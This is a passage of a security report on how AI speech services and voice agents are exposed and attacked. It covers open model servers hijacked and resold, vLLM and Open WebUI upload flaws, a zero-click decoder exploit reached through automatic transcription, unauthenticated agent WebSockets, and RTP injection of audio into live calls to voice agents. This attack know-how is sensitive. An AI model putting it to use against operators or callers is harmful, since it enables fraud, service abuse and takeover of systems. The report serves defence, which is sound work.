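Counts of AI servers in general are much larger and rising. Censys (2026) found more than 294,000 addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools by July 2026, up from about 183,000 in October 2025, but gave no separate figure for speech. One of the fastest-growing tools was LiteLLM, whose exposed installations almost doubled over those nine months. LiteLLM forwards requests to models from several companies and stores the API keys for all of them. It listens on all addresses by default and requires a login only if the operator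 sets a master key, so it resembles Riva more closely than Ollama does.

These totals depend heavily on the method. SentinelLABS counted every Ollama host it saw over 293 days. More than a third of those hosts appeared only once, and about 23,000 persistent hosts produced three quarters of all the observations. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports a similar number, just over 25,000, from a single search in April 2026. The same search found 1,139 in September 2025, but the author cautions that the search engine had also become better at recognising Ollama.

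A server that responds may still require a login. The security company Intruder tested for this by sending "Hello" to exposed Ollama servers that listed a model, and reported that a surprising number could be used without authentication.

Some of the Riva servers that Trend Micro found may also still be running a vulnerable version. Girnus and colleagues examined exposed servers running Chroma, a database for AI applications, and concluded that operators install most of them once and never update them. Riva's operators may do the same.

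### Evidence of abuse

Criminals exploit open AI servers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 against honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what intruders do. The people behind the campaign searched for open endpoints, checked that they worked and sold access to them. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in 'Operation Bizarre Bazaar'* lists default ports and unauthenticated interfaces among the main targets, and Riva's quick-start installation had both.

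The security company Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoys between March and May 2026. Each used an open Ollama or LiteLLM server as the free language model behind their own AI agent. Two of the agents were built for hacking, and one had instructions to attack a French auction site. The operators gained access by entering the decoy's address in their own program, without exploiting a software flaw.

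The cloud security company Wiz reported in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* (August 2026) that intruders searched the memory of LiteLLM decoys for the master key. Wiz advises companies to treat any unauthenticated server on the internet as already compromised.

All of these cases involve language models and the tools around them. There appears to be no published case of an outsider abusing an exposed Riva server or a comparable speech service. The US cybersecurity agency CISA marked the exploitation of CVE-2025-23243 as "none", but it made that entry on 11 March 2025, the day the record appeared, so the entry is weak evidence about what happened later.

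The lack of cases is weak evidence that speech servers are safe, because the decoys these companies name imitate text-based tools and would not have attracted someone looking for a speech recogniser. Speech servers may also be less tempting, because a reseller can find customers for a stolen language model more easily than for a transcription service. Free speech synthesis would still be useful to anyone who makes fraudulent calls.

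## Uploaded files that harm the software before the model runs

A login would have kept strangers off the open Riva servers, but it does little to stop a harmful file that arrives through a legitimate account, such as a stranger's voicemail that an employee uploads. Before the model receives any of that voicemail, the server must accept the file, usually store a copy, and decode it. Since 2025, researchers have published flaws in each of these steps. In most cases, the harmful file could pass for an ordinary recording.

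### A size limit applied too late

vLLM, the model-serving program, rejects audio uploads larger than 25 MB unless the operator changes the setting. Such a limit protects the server's memory only if it takes effect before the file fills that memory. According to OSV's *GHSA-v82g-2437-67m2* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, vLLM's transcription and translation endpoints copied the whole upload into memory first and compared its size with the limit later. If an attacker had sent a 10 GB file, the server would have needed about 10 GB of memory before rejecting it.

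The flaw was easy to miss because the rejection itself worked. An operator who tested the limit with a 30 MB file would have seen the right error message.

The flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2026-55646*, lists versions 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 as affected and 0.24.0 as fixed. An attack could crash the server but could not expose data or run code, and the sender needed an API key if the operator required one. The evidence comes from an analysis of the code, not from crashing a real server, so it does not show how large an upload a typical installation would survive. Operators who ran vLLM behind a proxy that limited request size already had some protection.

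OSV suggests checking the stated size of the upload before reading it, if a reliable figure is available. Because that figure may be missing or wrong, the server should then read the file in pieces and stop one byte past the 25 MB limit. The extra byte is enough to prove that the file is too large, so the server never has to hold more of it.

### Fetching from an address the sender chose

Before version 0.11.0, vLLM fetched recordings from almost any web address a sender supplied. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) describes the problem, CVE-2025-6242, as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests for them. The server is usually inside the company's network, so it can reach machines that an outsider can't.

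The address can lead to an internal control program instead of a recording. vLLM will then fail to decode the reply, but the control program has already received the request and may have acted on it. OSV gives the example of a false report about how much memory a model server is using, which could cause the software that manages a group of servers to add or remove machines wrongly, or shut the system down. An attacker can also try many internal addresses and learn from the error messages and response times which machines exist.

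vLLM's developers responded by adding the list of permitted domains that the program's manual now recommends. An operator who upgraded and left the list empty gained little, much like a Riva operator who upgraded without turning on mutual TLS. According to vLLM's *Security*, a guide for operators, the list also covers recordings that the server fetches for batch transcription.

Attackers could also get around the list. Before fetching anything, vLLM split the address into its parts and compared the host name with the permitted domains. A different library then split the address again to make the connection. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026) explains that the two libraries interpreted backslashes differently, so an attacker could write an address that passed the check but connected to a different host. The developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-24779, in version 0.14.1 in January 2026.

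The fix worked for only one of vLLM's two functions for fetching media. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026), the other function used a third library that parsed backslashes differently from the new check, so the same kind of address got past the check again in versions 0.15.1 and 0.16.0. Version 0.17.0 fixed this. A more robust design would parse the address once and use the result for both the check and the connection.

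A permitted website can also redirect the server to an address that is not on the list. vLLM advises operators to consider turning redirects off.

Operators might prefer to block unwanted connections in the network itself, where it doesn't matter how a library reads an address. But OSV points out that a model server has legitimate reasons to contact other internal machines, and a filter can't easily distinguish those requests from ones that an attacker caused. A separate fetching program with no access to the internal network would avoid this problem, but operators would have to maintain another program. Companies that only need uploads can refuse web addresses.

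### Storing a file under the sender's name

Open WebUI is an open-source web interface for chatting with language models, which companies can run for their staff. When a user uploads a recording for transcription, the server keeps a copy. It gave each copy a random name but kept the original file extension, such as ".wav". GitLab's *CVE-2026-45315* (2026) describes how one user could exploit this to attack another.

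The file name's ending mattered because users could open the stored copies in a browser. Open WebUI's server sent a file ending in ".wav" as audio and one ending in ".html" as a web page. A single file can be valid as both, because audio software often ignores extra data after the end of the sound and browsers skip much of what they can't interpret. An attacker could upload a genuine recording that also contained a script, and give it a name ending in ".html".

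Open WebUI checked the type of each upload, but it relied on the type the sender declared. Even examining the file's contents might not have helped, because the file was a valid recording.

The attacker then had to get another user to click a link to the stored copy. The victim's browser would run the script as if it were part of Open WebUI. According to vuln.today's *Open WebUI CVE-2026-45315* (2026), which reproduces the original advisory, the script could steal the token that kept the victim logged in, which the attacker could use to take over the account. An administrator's account would be the most valuable, because administrators can install plugins that run code on the server. The advisory describes running code this way only as a theoretical possibility.

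The flaw scored 8.7 out of 10 for severity, and by default any verified user could upload recordings. The advisory suggests three fixes, any one of which would be enough to stop the attack:

- The server can choose the ending itself, from a fixed list of audio types.
- It can instruct browsers to download stored files without displaying them.
- It can keep the login token in a cookie that scripts can't read.

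Version 0.9.3 fixed the flaw in May 2026. Operators who could not upgrade immediately could withdraw the transcription permission from ordinary users, who would then lose the feature.

This was at least the third flaw to come from file names at the same endpoint. GitLab's *CVE-2024-8060* (2025) describes one in which a logged-in attacker could choose a name that made the server overwrite important files and possibly run the attacker's code with full privileges. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-8060 open-webui* lists all versions before 0.5.17 as vulnerable. In a smaller flaw, CVE-2026-28786, which became public in March 2026, a badly formed name caused an error message that revealed where the server kept its data. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2764* (2026) notes that the audio function was the only one of Open WebUI's three upload functions that didn't already clean file names.

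By version 0.9.2 the audio function cleaned the file name too, but it still kept the sender's file extension. The developers seem to have removed the dangerous parts of the name one at a time. If the server had generated the whole name, including the extension, none of the three attacks would have worked.

### Small files that decode into gigabytes

CVE-2026-54233 shows how much a recording can grow when the server decodes it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3404* (2026) describes a test on vLLM 0.19.0 with a 25 MB file in Opus, compressed to 6 kilobits a second. At that rate, 25 MB would hold

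25,000,000 × 8 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 33,300 seconds, or about 9.3 hours.

OSV gives about 8.7 hours, probably because the file format needs some of the space for its own labels. The decoder turned the recording into 48,000 samples a second with 4 bytes each, so the samples came to

8.7 × 3,600 × 48,000 × 4 ≈ 6.0 billion bytes.

The advisory's figure is about 5.7 GB, which is close to this if a gigabyte means 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes. The file grew to roughly 230 times its original size. Security researchers call such a file a decompression bomb.

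vLLM then made matters worse. The decoder produced the sound in many short pieces, and the software kept all of them in memory before joining them into one continuous list. That list needed as much space again while the pieces were still there. The two copies account for about 11.4 GB, and the total peaked at about 14.9 GB for a single request. Other working copies presumably make up the rest.

Each byte an attacker sent here used up about 600 bytes of memory, compared with roughly one byte in the flaw with the late size check. A home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second can send 25 MB in 20 seconds, and five requests of that size at once would overwhelm a server with 64 GB of memory.

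Even a valid file could have strained the server. At 16 kilobits a second, a rate that real services use, 25 MB holds almost three and a half hours of sound and decodes to 2.4 GB. An employee could have caused the problem by accident by uploading a recording of a long meeting.

vLLM had two limits that might seem relevant, and neither helped. The 25 MB limit measured the compressed file, which was within it. According to vLLM, the other setting, 30 seconds by default, determines when the software splits a long recording or, for some models, rejects it. This happened only after the decoder had finished, by which time the memory was already in use. The setting exists because speech models work on short clips, and it was never a memory limit.

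Decoding the recording in 30-second clips would have avoided most of the problem. At 48,000 samples a second, each clip takes up only 5.76 MB. If the software had passed each clip to the model and discarded it before decoding the next, a nine-hour recording would still have needed a lot of computing time, but little memory.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026) dates the advisory to 17 June 2026 and links to the release that followed version 0.23.0. vLLM now lists several limits that apply before or during decoding:

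| What the limit covers | Default |
|---|---|
| Data downloaded from a web address | 256 MB |
| Compressed audio file, from any source | 25 MB |
| Length of the decoded sound | 600 seconds |
| Memory for the decoded samples | 256 MiB, about 268 million bytes |
| Memory for embeddings supplied by the sender | 2 GiB, about 2.1 billion bytes |

The memory limit is needed alongside the length limit because a sender can falsify the sampling rate used to calculate length. Software divides the number of samples by the rate stored in the file, so if the stored rate is ten times the true one, a 100-minute recording appears to last only ten minutes. A false rate doesn't affect the memory limit, which is based on the actual number of samples.

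Embeddings can expand even more than audio. A compact format lets a sender specify a huge table that is almost all zeros, and a few hundred bytes can become hundreds of gigabytes when the server fills in the zeros. vLLM now checks the size of the full table before building it.

With its default limits, vLLM rejects hour-long recordings, so a company that transcribes long meetings has to raise the limits or split the recordings before sending them. An hour of single-channel sound at 48,000 samples a second takes up about 691 MB, well over the default of 256 MiB. The limits also apply to each request separately, so a hundred requests that each use the full 256 MiB would need almost 27 GB. An operator therefore also needs to limit how many recordings the server decodes at once and how many requests each caller can make.

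### A decoder that ran before anyone opened the message

A decompression bomb works even if the decoder has no bugs, but a bug can have worse consequences. Decoders are complicated programs that have to run fast, and they read sizes and positions from a file that a stranger may have written. If a decoder reserves too little memory for part of the file and writes past the end of that memory, an attacker may be able to replace parts of the running program and take control of it.

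In January 2026, Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, showed that an AI feature had exposed such a decoder to strangers. Google Messages, an Android texting app, transcribes audio attachments automatically, so the phone decodes each one when it arrives, before the recipient opens the message. Researchers call an attack through this route "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything.

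The phone used any decoder it had on audio attachments, including the Dolby Unified Decoder, which handles two formats used mostly for films and television. Project Zero points out that Android phones have no software for recording in these formats, so a genuine voice message would hardly ever use them. The phone still ran the decoder on any attachment in either format, and the decoder contained a memory error, CVE-2025-54957. On a Pixel 9, the team combined this error with a flaw in a hardware driver and gained full control of the phone.

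Automatic transcription made the memory error dangerous because it passed strangers' files to the decoder. The error itself had nothing to do with AI, and the same decoder is much less exposed in a television that plays sound only from a few trusted streaming services. One of the researchers had already reported another flaw, in a Samsung decoder for Monkey's Audio, another format that phones can decode.

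The work took less effort than the team had expected. After about three weeks of preparation, they found the Dolby error in less than two days, and they needed about eight person-weeks to exploit it. The driver took another three weeks. They built the attack partly because manufacturers had questioned whether anyone could exploit such flaws in practice. The attack shows what a well-funded attacker could do, but it isn't evidence that anyone had used the Dolby error against real victims.

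Fixing the error took much longer than finding it:

| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | Project Zero reports the error to Dolby | 0 |
| 18 September 2025 | First fix, for ChromeOS | 84 |
| 8 October 2025 | Google's Pixel team receives the fix from Dolby | 104 |
| 15 October 2025 | Project Zero publishes the error | 111 |
| 12 November 2025 | Samsung is the first to fix Android phones | 139 |
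| 5 January 2026 | Google fixes Pixel phones | 193 |

Pixel owners were exposed to a publicly known flaw for 82 days. Project Zero partly blames Dolby's advisory, in which Dolby said that outside Pixel and other Android phones the usual result was a crash or restart of the media player. Most malformed files cause only a crash, even with the worst memory errors, so the usual result is a poor guide to what a carefully made file can do.

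Android's severity rules probably also contributed to the delay. Android rated the error as moderate because the decoder runs in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do, but Samsung rated it as critical. Android also rated the driver flaw as moderate at first, so both halves of a complete attack had low priority. It has since changed its rules to treat future errors like the Dolby one as critical. The Dolby decoder also isn't part of Android, so Google can't update it through the Play Store. Owners of other phones have to wait for the manufacturer, and often for their mobile network as well.

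Apple devices include the same decoder, but Project Zero could not exploit it in the versions they tested on Macs and iPhones. The compiler, the program that turns source code into a working application, had added checks to those versions that keep each write within the memory reserved for it. The decoder still contains the mistaken calculation, but the checks prevent it from writing past the end of that memory. They also make the software somewhat slower. Project Zero argues that using these checks in all media libraries would prevent many attacks of this kind, and that developers who can't accept the slowdown should at least use them in testing.

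The Pixel 9's sandbox was also weaker than it should have been, because it did not enforce a filter that restricts which operating-system functions a decoder can call. Android's public code includes this filter, and the Samsung S24 enforces it. The team estimates that the filter would have added at least a person-month to their work. It would not have stopped them, because a decoder needs the functions they used to reach the faulty driver. They recommend testing such protections regularly, ideally before every release, to catch any that are missing.

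Their main recommendation is that phones should not use rarely needed decoders on unopened messages. Manufacturers should also review how each new AI feature changes which software strangers can reach, since a feature that searches or summarises messages often has to process them before the user opens them.

Project Zero (2026) reported in May that the Dolby attack also worked on the Pixel 10 after fairly small changes, provided the phone lacked the January update. The phone no longer had the faulty driver, but the team found a serious flaw in its replacement during a two-hour review. The same developers had apparently written both drivers. This time Android rated the flaw as high severity from the start, and Google fixed it in 71 days. It was the first Android driver flaw reported by this researcher that a manufacturer had fixed within 90 days.

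### Safe file handling

These cases give any service that accepts recordings a reason to limit the file formats and codecs it allows. The company that wants summaries of its voicemails probably needs only two or three audio formats, so its server can reject everything else before a decoder starts. The server has to check the file's contents, because the sender controls both the name and the declared type. It also has to restrict the codec, because an MP4 file usually contains AAC but can also contain Dolby sound. A rule that allows all MP4 files could therefore expose the decoder that the operator wanted to avoid. Some genuine recordings will fail these checks, and their senders will have to convert them.

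The server should limit the size of the compressed file as it arrives and of the decoded audio as the decoder produces it. The decoder should also run as a separate process with its own memory limit. If a file gets past the other limits, the operating system can stop that process, and the request fails without crashing the model server.

The same process does not need an internet connection, API keys or access to the company's other files. Withholding these makes an attack more difficult and limits what the attacker can take if only the decoder is vulnerable. It would not repair a faulty decoder, and an attacker may still escape the sandbox through a second flaw, as the Pixel 9 shows.

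Most services don't need to fetch recordings from web addresses. Those that do should allow only the domains they use and check the domain again after every redirect.

If the company keeps the original recordings, the server should choose their full file names and store them where browsers can't open them directly. Deleting each original after transcription would remove the storage risk, but it would also destroy evidence. An investigator who wants to know why the assistant misbehaved will need the original file, because a transcript or converted copy may no longer contain whatever caused the problem.

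## Live audio streams and internal connections

A voice agent responds during a live call, before there is a complete recording to examine, so its operator has to rely on knowing where the stream comes from. This is difficult because a phone call passes through several machines on its way to the model, and each may accept whatever the previous one sends.

### How a call reaches a voice agent

When a customer calls a company that uses a voice agent, signalling messages, usually in SIP, set up the call. They include the caller's number and the network address and port where each side will receive sound. The sound travels separately in Real-time Transport Protocol (RTP) packets. Each packet usually holds 20 milliseconds of speech, which takes up 160 bytes in the telephone codec G.711, so each direction of the call needs 50 packets a second.

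The two ends often can't reach each other directly, so a relay forwards packets between them. A company with its own phone system also has a switch that routes each call.

The last stage is often a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open, because much AI software doesn't handle RTP. When a call comes in, Twilio, a company that connects phone lines to software, sends the operator's server a web request called a webhook. The server replies with a WebSocket address, and Twilio connects to it and streams the audio. LiveKit, which makes software for live voice and video, documents this arrangement for agents on its platform. The agent's server then forwards the audio to the model, which another company may run.

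An attacker can always ring the number and play a recording. Other points along the path may let an attacker skip the call, or insert sound into somebody else's:

| Point on the path | What passes through it | How an outsider could insert audio |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | The caller's number and the addresses for the sound | Call under a forged number |
| Network links | RTP packets | Alter or add packets on an unencrypted link |
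| Relay | All the packets of a call | Send packets to a port that a call is using |
| Webhook | Notice of a new call | Send notice of a call that doesn't exist |
| WebSocket | The sound for the agent | Connect directly and pose as the phone company |
| Storage | Voicemails and call recordings | Save a file where software will transcribe it |

Forged caller numbers matter if an agent uses them to look up accounts. Enable Security's *May 2026* (2026), a newsletter from a company that tests phone and video-call systems, describes research on forged caller identity by a team at Tsinghua University. A signalling message can contain the caller's identity in several places, and programs along the path disagree about which one to use. A caller can therefore authenticate under one identity and appear to the recipient under another. The team tested six open-source phone servers and seven commercial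 services, among other products, and found such problems throughout.

### Agents that accepted any connection

Twilio connects to the agent's WebSocket from outside, so the server has to be reachable from the internet. According to Twilio's *Media Streams Configuration*, operators must allow these connections from any public address, and the application must check a signature that Twilio sends. Operators therefore can't use a firewall to restrict access to Twilio's own addresses, and if the application omits the signature check, anyone can connect.

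OSV's *GHSA-q5r4-47m9-5mc7* (2026) describes how the phone module in PraisonAI, an open-source program for running teams of AI agents, accepted any client that connected to its media-stream endpoint. For each connection, the module used the operator's key to open a paid session with OpenAI's Realtime API and passed on the client's audio. NVD's *CVE-2026-40116 Detail* (2026) lists 4.5.128 as the fixed version.

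An attack was possible if the operator was running the phone module with an OpenAI key and the attacker could reach it. The attacker did not need a password or a phone call. The module listened on all of the machine's addresses, and the operator could also make it public through ngrok, a service that gives a program on a private machine a public web address.

PraisonAI also set no limit on the number of connections or the rate of messages. Each message could be as large as 16 MB, the default in the web server it used. The audio is encoded as text, which takes up a third more space, so a 16 MB message can hold about 25 minutes of telephone audio, while a normal one holds a fiftieth of a second. An attacker could have run up the operator's bill, used up the server's memory or kept real callers from getting through.

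OSV's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 reflects only this loss of service. But the module also sent the model's replies back to whoever had connected, so a stranger could have held a conversation with the agent or tested crafted recordings on it. Any further harm would have depended on which tools the operator had given the agent.

The advisory's sample fix checks Twilio's signature and allows at most 20 connections at once. But the signature check runs only if the operator has supplied the secret token it needs. Without the token, the server would still accept connections from strangers, up to 20 at a time.

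The other flaw was in Pipecat, an open-source framework for building voice agents. Its development runner, a tool for trying out an agent before release, also accepted WebSocket connections from anyone. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2878* (2026), this could let an outsider end other people's calls.

When Twilio opens a stream, its first message includes an identifier for the call. Pipecat stored that identifier with the operator's Twilio credentials so it could hang up when the agent finished. But an attacker who connected directly could supply the identifier of a different call. When the attacker's session ended, Pipecat would send Twilio an authenticated request to end that other call. The flaw also affected connections for Telnyx and Plivo, two of Twilio's competitors.

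This attack had more preconditions:

- The development runner had to be reachable from outside. By default it accepts connections only from its own machine, but developers who test with real calls commonly give it a public address so that the phone company can connect.
- The operator had to have configured credentials for one of the three phone companies.
- The attacker needed the identifier of a call in progress on the operator's account. Twilio's identifiers are too long to guess, so it would have to come from somewhere like a log or an error message.

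The advisory's demonstration used a stand-in for Twilio's server, and no real call ended. OSV's *CVE-2026-54695* (2026) lists 1.4.0 as the fixed version. This flaw also scored 7.5. It is harder to exploit than PraisonAI's, but the score gives extra weight to harm outside the vulnerable program, in this case to the operator's phone account.

OpenClaw, the self-hosted assistant, had related flaws in its voice-call extension. OSV's *CVE-2026-32062* (2026) describes versions from February 2026 that accepted media connections before checking the stream, which let strangers tie up the server. OSV's *CVE-2026-29606* (2026) covers an optional setting for users of ngrok's free tier that made the extension accept webhooks without a valid Twilio signature. All these flaws became public between March and July 2026, so leaving out such checks seems to be common. Developers can easily miss the problem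 because the agent works in test calls with or without the check.

### Using the operator's credentials for a stranger

In the PraisonAI and Pipecat attacks, OpenAI and Twilio would have had no reason to refuse, because the requests came from the operator's own server with valid credentials and contained no sign that a stranger had started them. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that, like this server, uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

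This is dangerous partly because the attacker never needs to see the key. If the operator notices strange charges and replaces the key, the server will use the new one for the attacker's sessions too, and the operator will keep paying for them. The phone company's or model provider's logs will show only the operator's server. If the provider limits each key's usage, the attacker's sessions also count against the limit for real customers.

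The potential harm depends on what the credentials allow. Pipecat's flaw only let outsiders hang up calls, but a Twilio account's main credentials also let their holder place calls and retrieve recordings. A similar mistake in code that transfers calls could have let a stranger redirect a customer to a number the stranger chose.

Checking the connection would have prevented both attacks. The attack on Pipecat also depended on the server accepting a call identifier from the client. A server can instead identify each call from a genuine webhook, create a separate, unguessable WebSocket address for it, and refuse to act on any other call through that connection.

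### Inserting sound into somebody else's call

An attacker may also be able to add sound to a real call before it reaches the agent's WebSocket. *Rtpengine* (Gauci, July 2025) describes how this could happen through rtpengine, a widely used open-source relay. The flaw, CVE-2025-53399, came from how the relay determined each caller's network address.

Many phones sit behind a router that shares one public address among several devices. Such a phone may give a private address in its signalling, which the relay can't reach. Relays often solve this by waiting for the phone's first packets and sending the other side's audio to the address they came from. Engineers call this latching or address learning.

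Twilio's *Risks Associated with using Symmetric RTP* points out that unencrypted RTP has no authentication. An outsider who sends packets to the right port at the right time can therefore pass for the caller. If the relay forwards those packets, the outsider has inserted sound into the call, an attack known as RTP Inject. If the relay also adopts the outsider's address, it sends the outsider the sound meant for the caller, which is known as RTP Bleed. With address learning, an attacker can do either from anywhere on the internet, whereas on an ordinary network link they would have to be between the two parties.

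rtpengine has four modes for learning a source address. The immediate mode adopts the source of the first packet. The delayed mode, which is the default, waits three seconds and then adopts the source of the next packet. The heuristic mode also waits three seconds but is meant to prefer an address that matches the signalling. The fourth mode turns learning off. A separate setting, strict source, makes the relay keep checking that packets come from the address it has learned.

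Gauci found that every mode had a weakness in versions up to mr13.3.1.4. Strict source helped only when learning was off. In the other modes the relay could learn the attacker's address, and strict source would then enforce the wrong one. The fixed version, mr13.4.1.1, changes less than an operator might expect:

| Learning mode | Before the fix | After the fix | After the fix, with strict source |
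|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Insertion and diversion | Insertion and diversion | Insertion and diversion |
| Delayed (default) | Insertion and diversion | Insertion and diversion | Insertion and diversion |
| Heuristic | Insertion and diversion | Insertion; diversion of up to 5 packets | Up to 5 packets of each |
| Off | Insertion | Insertion | Neither |

An operator who upgrades but keeps the default mode is still exposed to both attacks on unencrypted calls. The upgrade mainly improves the heuristic mode. Combining that mode with strict source limits an attacker to about five packets, or a tenth of a second of sound, which is too short for a spoken instruction. Gauci recommends this combination for many live systems because it still works for phones behind routers.

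Enable Security rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The score is 6.9, or medium, in the record reproduced in *CVE-2025-53399* (2025) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. According to GCVE (2025), CISA listed only a demonstration of the attack and judged that attackers could not automate it. CISA made that entry on the day the record appeared, as it did with the Riva flaw. Its judgement about automation is debatable, because Gauci's demonstration used a short program that sent packets to a whole range of ports without knowing which were in use.

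### Why encryption didn't prevent it

The usual advice for protecting calls is to use SRTP, the secure version of RTP. It encrypts the sound in each packet and normally adds an authentication tag, a short code computed from the packet and a secret key that the two sides share. The recipient can compute the tag again and should discard the packet if the two tags differ, as they almost certainly will if someone without the key has altered or forged the packet.

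The tag gives no protection unless the receiver checks it. Vulnerable versions of rtpengine did not check it when relaying calls that used SDES, a method that sends the keys in the signalling. They forwarded packets with a wrong or missing tag, and even a nonsense packet from an outsider could cause the relay to learn the outsider's address.

Encryption still limited the damage somewhat. A diverted packet remains unreadable without the key, and a phone or agent that checks tags itself should reject an inserted one. The most certain effect on an encrypted call is silence, because the relay sends the sound to the attacker instead of the other party. An operator who relied on the relay to reject forged packets had no protection against them at that point.

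The fixed version adds a setting called recrypt, which makes the relay decrypt each packet and encrypt it again. The relay has to check the packet's tag before decrypting it. In Gauci's tests on SDES calls, recrypt stopped both attacks in every learning mode. Operators have to choose the setting, and it gives the relay more work.

Browser calls use a different method, DTLS, in which the two ends agree on keys over the same path as the audio. For these calls, rtpengine did check the tag, but only after learning the address, so an attacker could divert a call but not insert anything into it. The developers fixed this by moving the check before the learning step, without adding a setting.

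### What this means for voice agents

rtpengine is general telephone software, and there appears to be no published case of anyone using this flaw against a voice agent. The consequences for voice agents are therefore an inference from how calls reach them. If an agent receives its sound through a vulnerable relay, inserted packets would reach it as part of the customer's call.

Inserting audio into a live call could be worse than calling the agent directly. Suppose a bank's agent asks a customer for a PIN at the start of a call. A spoken request inserted a minute later would arrive after the agent had approved the call. A human employee would probably notice a new voice, but an agent that works from a transcript may receive only the words. The attacker would also control the exact contents of each packet, so the attack is a form of digital delivery and suits computed perturbations.

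In practice, the attacker has to find a suitable call and act at the right moment, probably without hearing what the agent is saying. The customer's own packets may keep arriving and garble the result. An attacker who also diverts the agent's side of the call can hear the replies, but the customer then hears nothing and may hang up.

Many operators of voice agents can avoid the problem more easily than an ordinary phone company can. A relay that receives all its calls from one provider, at fixed addresses, has little need to learn addresses from incoming packets. Its operator can turn off learning, switch on strict source and block packets from all other addresses. Twilio keeps latching off by default on the links that carry calls to customers' own phone systems, and recommends turning it on only if audio can't get through any other way.

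In November 2026, Enable Security's *Tags › Freeswitch* (2026) reported the same kind of flaw as rtpengine's in FreeSWITCH, an open-source phone switch (CVE-2026-119293). The company had told the developers about it in June 2025. Version 1.11.2, released in August 2026, adds two settings that reduce the risk, but both are off by default, so upgrading alone doesn't help.

Engineers are still debating better solutions, one of which uses the stream number that every RTP packet carries. Each side would announce its number in the signalling, and the relay would learn an address only from packets with that number. Enable Security's *October 2025* (2025) mentions possible problems with the proposal, but by May 2026 Gauci was calling it the most promising direction. The number has 32 bits, so an outsider would have to guess among about four billion values, but anyone who can see the packets can copy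 it.

### Folders and queues that start a transcription

Some recordings reach a model without a live connection. In voicemail-to-text, for example, the storage service can start a small program whenever the phone system saves a message in a folder. The program sends the file for transcription and may pass the transcript to a text model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell storage that can do this.

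Anyone who can write to that folder can therefore give the model input. This is easy to overlook because storage permissions refer to reading and writing files, and an administrator who grants write access to a backup tool or a contractor may not know that a transcription program monitors the folder. The program is also a potential confused deputy, because it uses the operator's credentials to process any file that appears, and the sender never has to log in to the speech service.

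A message queue creates a similar risk. The transcription program takes jobs from a list that other programs add to, instead of watching a folder. Each job usually contains the location of a recording rather than the recording itself. Someone who can add a job may therefore be able to direct the program to a file in another folder or on an outside website, much as a sender could with vLLM's web addresses. Permission to write to the queue can thus give someone more access than permission to write to the folder.

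The published incidents involve people reading data without authorization. Enable Security's October 2025 newsletter reports that Hello Gym, a company that handles calls for gyms, exposed 1.6 million audio files, probably from storage meant for internal use. It also reports that Huddle01, a video-calling service, exposed more than 621,000 log entries through an unprotected server running Kafka, a popular message queue. Neither account mentions anyone adding files or messages, or automatic transcription.

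These cases still show that companies leave audio storage and queues open by mistake. The Kafka case more strongly suggests that outsiders could also add data, because Kafka allows both reading and writing unless the operator sets up permissions. Nobody reported testing whether Huddle01's server accepted new messages. An operator who finds such a server should check for added data as well as stolen data, since a planted recording might go unnoticed among thousands of real ones.

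Even a correct list of permissions can understate who is able to write to storage. The phone system writes each voicemail, but a stranger decides what it contains. Gauci described a more extreme example at a conference in 2026, using a system that recorded all incoming RTP packets. An attacker could send 50,000 packets a second, each holding 60 KB. That comes to

50,000 × 60 KB = 3,000,000 KB, or about 3 GB, every second,

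which would soon fill the disk. The attacker needs no access to the storage service, because the recording program saves everything. Audience members confirmed that this kind of abuse affects real systems that record calls for the police.

An operator can reduce these risks by storing incoming recordings in a separate folder that only the phone system can write to. The transcription program should read only from that folder and treat every file as untrusted, with the same size and format limits as uploads from strangers.

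### Whether to trust internal traffic

Many of these designs treat traffic inside the operator's own network as safe. There is a reasonable case for this, since an attacker has to get into the network before attacking anything there, and a service that accepts internal requests without further checks is faster and simpler to run. Encryption between services also requires certificates, and if one expires unnoticed on a phone system, customers may hear silence instead of an agent.

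Speed is a weak argument for leaving internal audio connections unencrypted. A G.711 call carries only 8,000 bytes a second in each direction, which is very little for a modern processor to encrypt. A WebSocket also stays open for the whole call, so the two machines have to verify each other only once, at the start. Simplicity is a better argument, particularly for a small company with nobody to look after certificates, but only if the network really is private.

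Some internal links are not encrypted. The October 2025 newsletter summarises work by researchers at the University of California San Diego and the University of Maryland, who received traffic from communications satellites. They found unencrypted voice calls on links that T-Mobile and the Mexican company TelMex used inside their own networks. A satellite sends its signal over a huge area, so anyone in that area with the right equipment could have listened. The researchers only listened, and inserting sound into such a link would be harder.

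Relays can also give outsiders a way in. TURN servers forward packets for browser users who can't connect directly, and the user chooses the destination. If the operator hasn't blocked internal addresses, an outsider can use the relay to reach machines behind it. Enable Security's *February 2026* (2026) describes an earlier compromise of Slack's TURN relay that gave access to the company's internal infrastructure on Amazon's cloud. It also reports a fix for coturn, an open-source TURN server. Before the fix, an attacker could get around coturn's list of forbidden addresses by writing an address in a different format. According to Enable Security's *DragonForce hides C2 in Teams TURN relays, FreeSWITCH and coturn advisory batches* (2026), coturn now blocks some internal address ranges and its own databases by default.

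Operators sometimes open the network deliberately, as developers did to test Pipecat with real calls. A tunnel program such as ngrok runs on the developer's machine and forwards requests from the internet, so they can appear to come from the machine itself. A server that exempts local connections from its checks would then exempt these requests too. Riva's exposed Triton ports were another internal connection that outsiders could reach.

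Intruders who get into a network may go unnoticed for months. Ribbon Communications, which supplies equipment to large phone companies, announced in October 2025 that state-backed hackers might have been in its network since December 2024, almost nine months before it noticed them. The company found that they had opened four customer files on two laptops, but it had no evidence that they had entered customers' systems. The case provides little evidence about tampering with calls.

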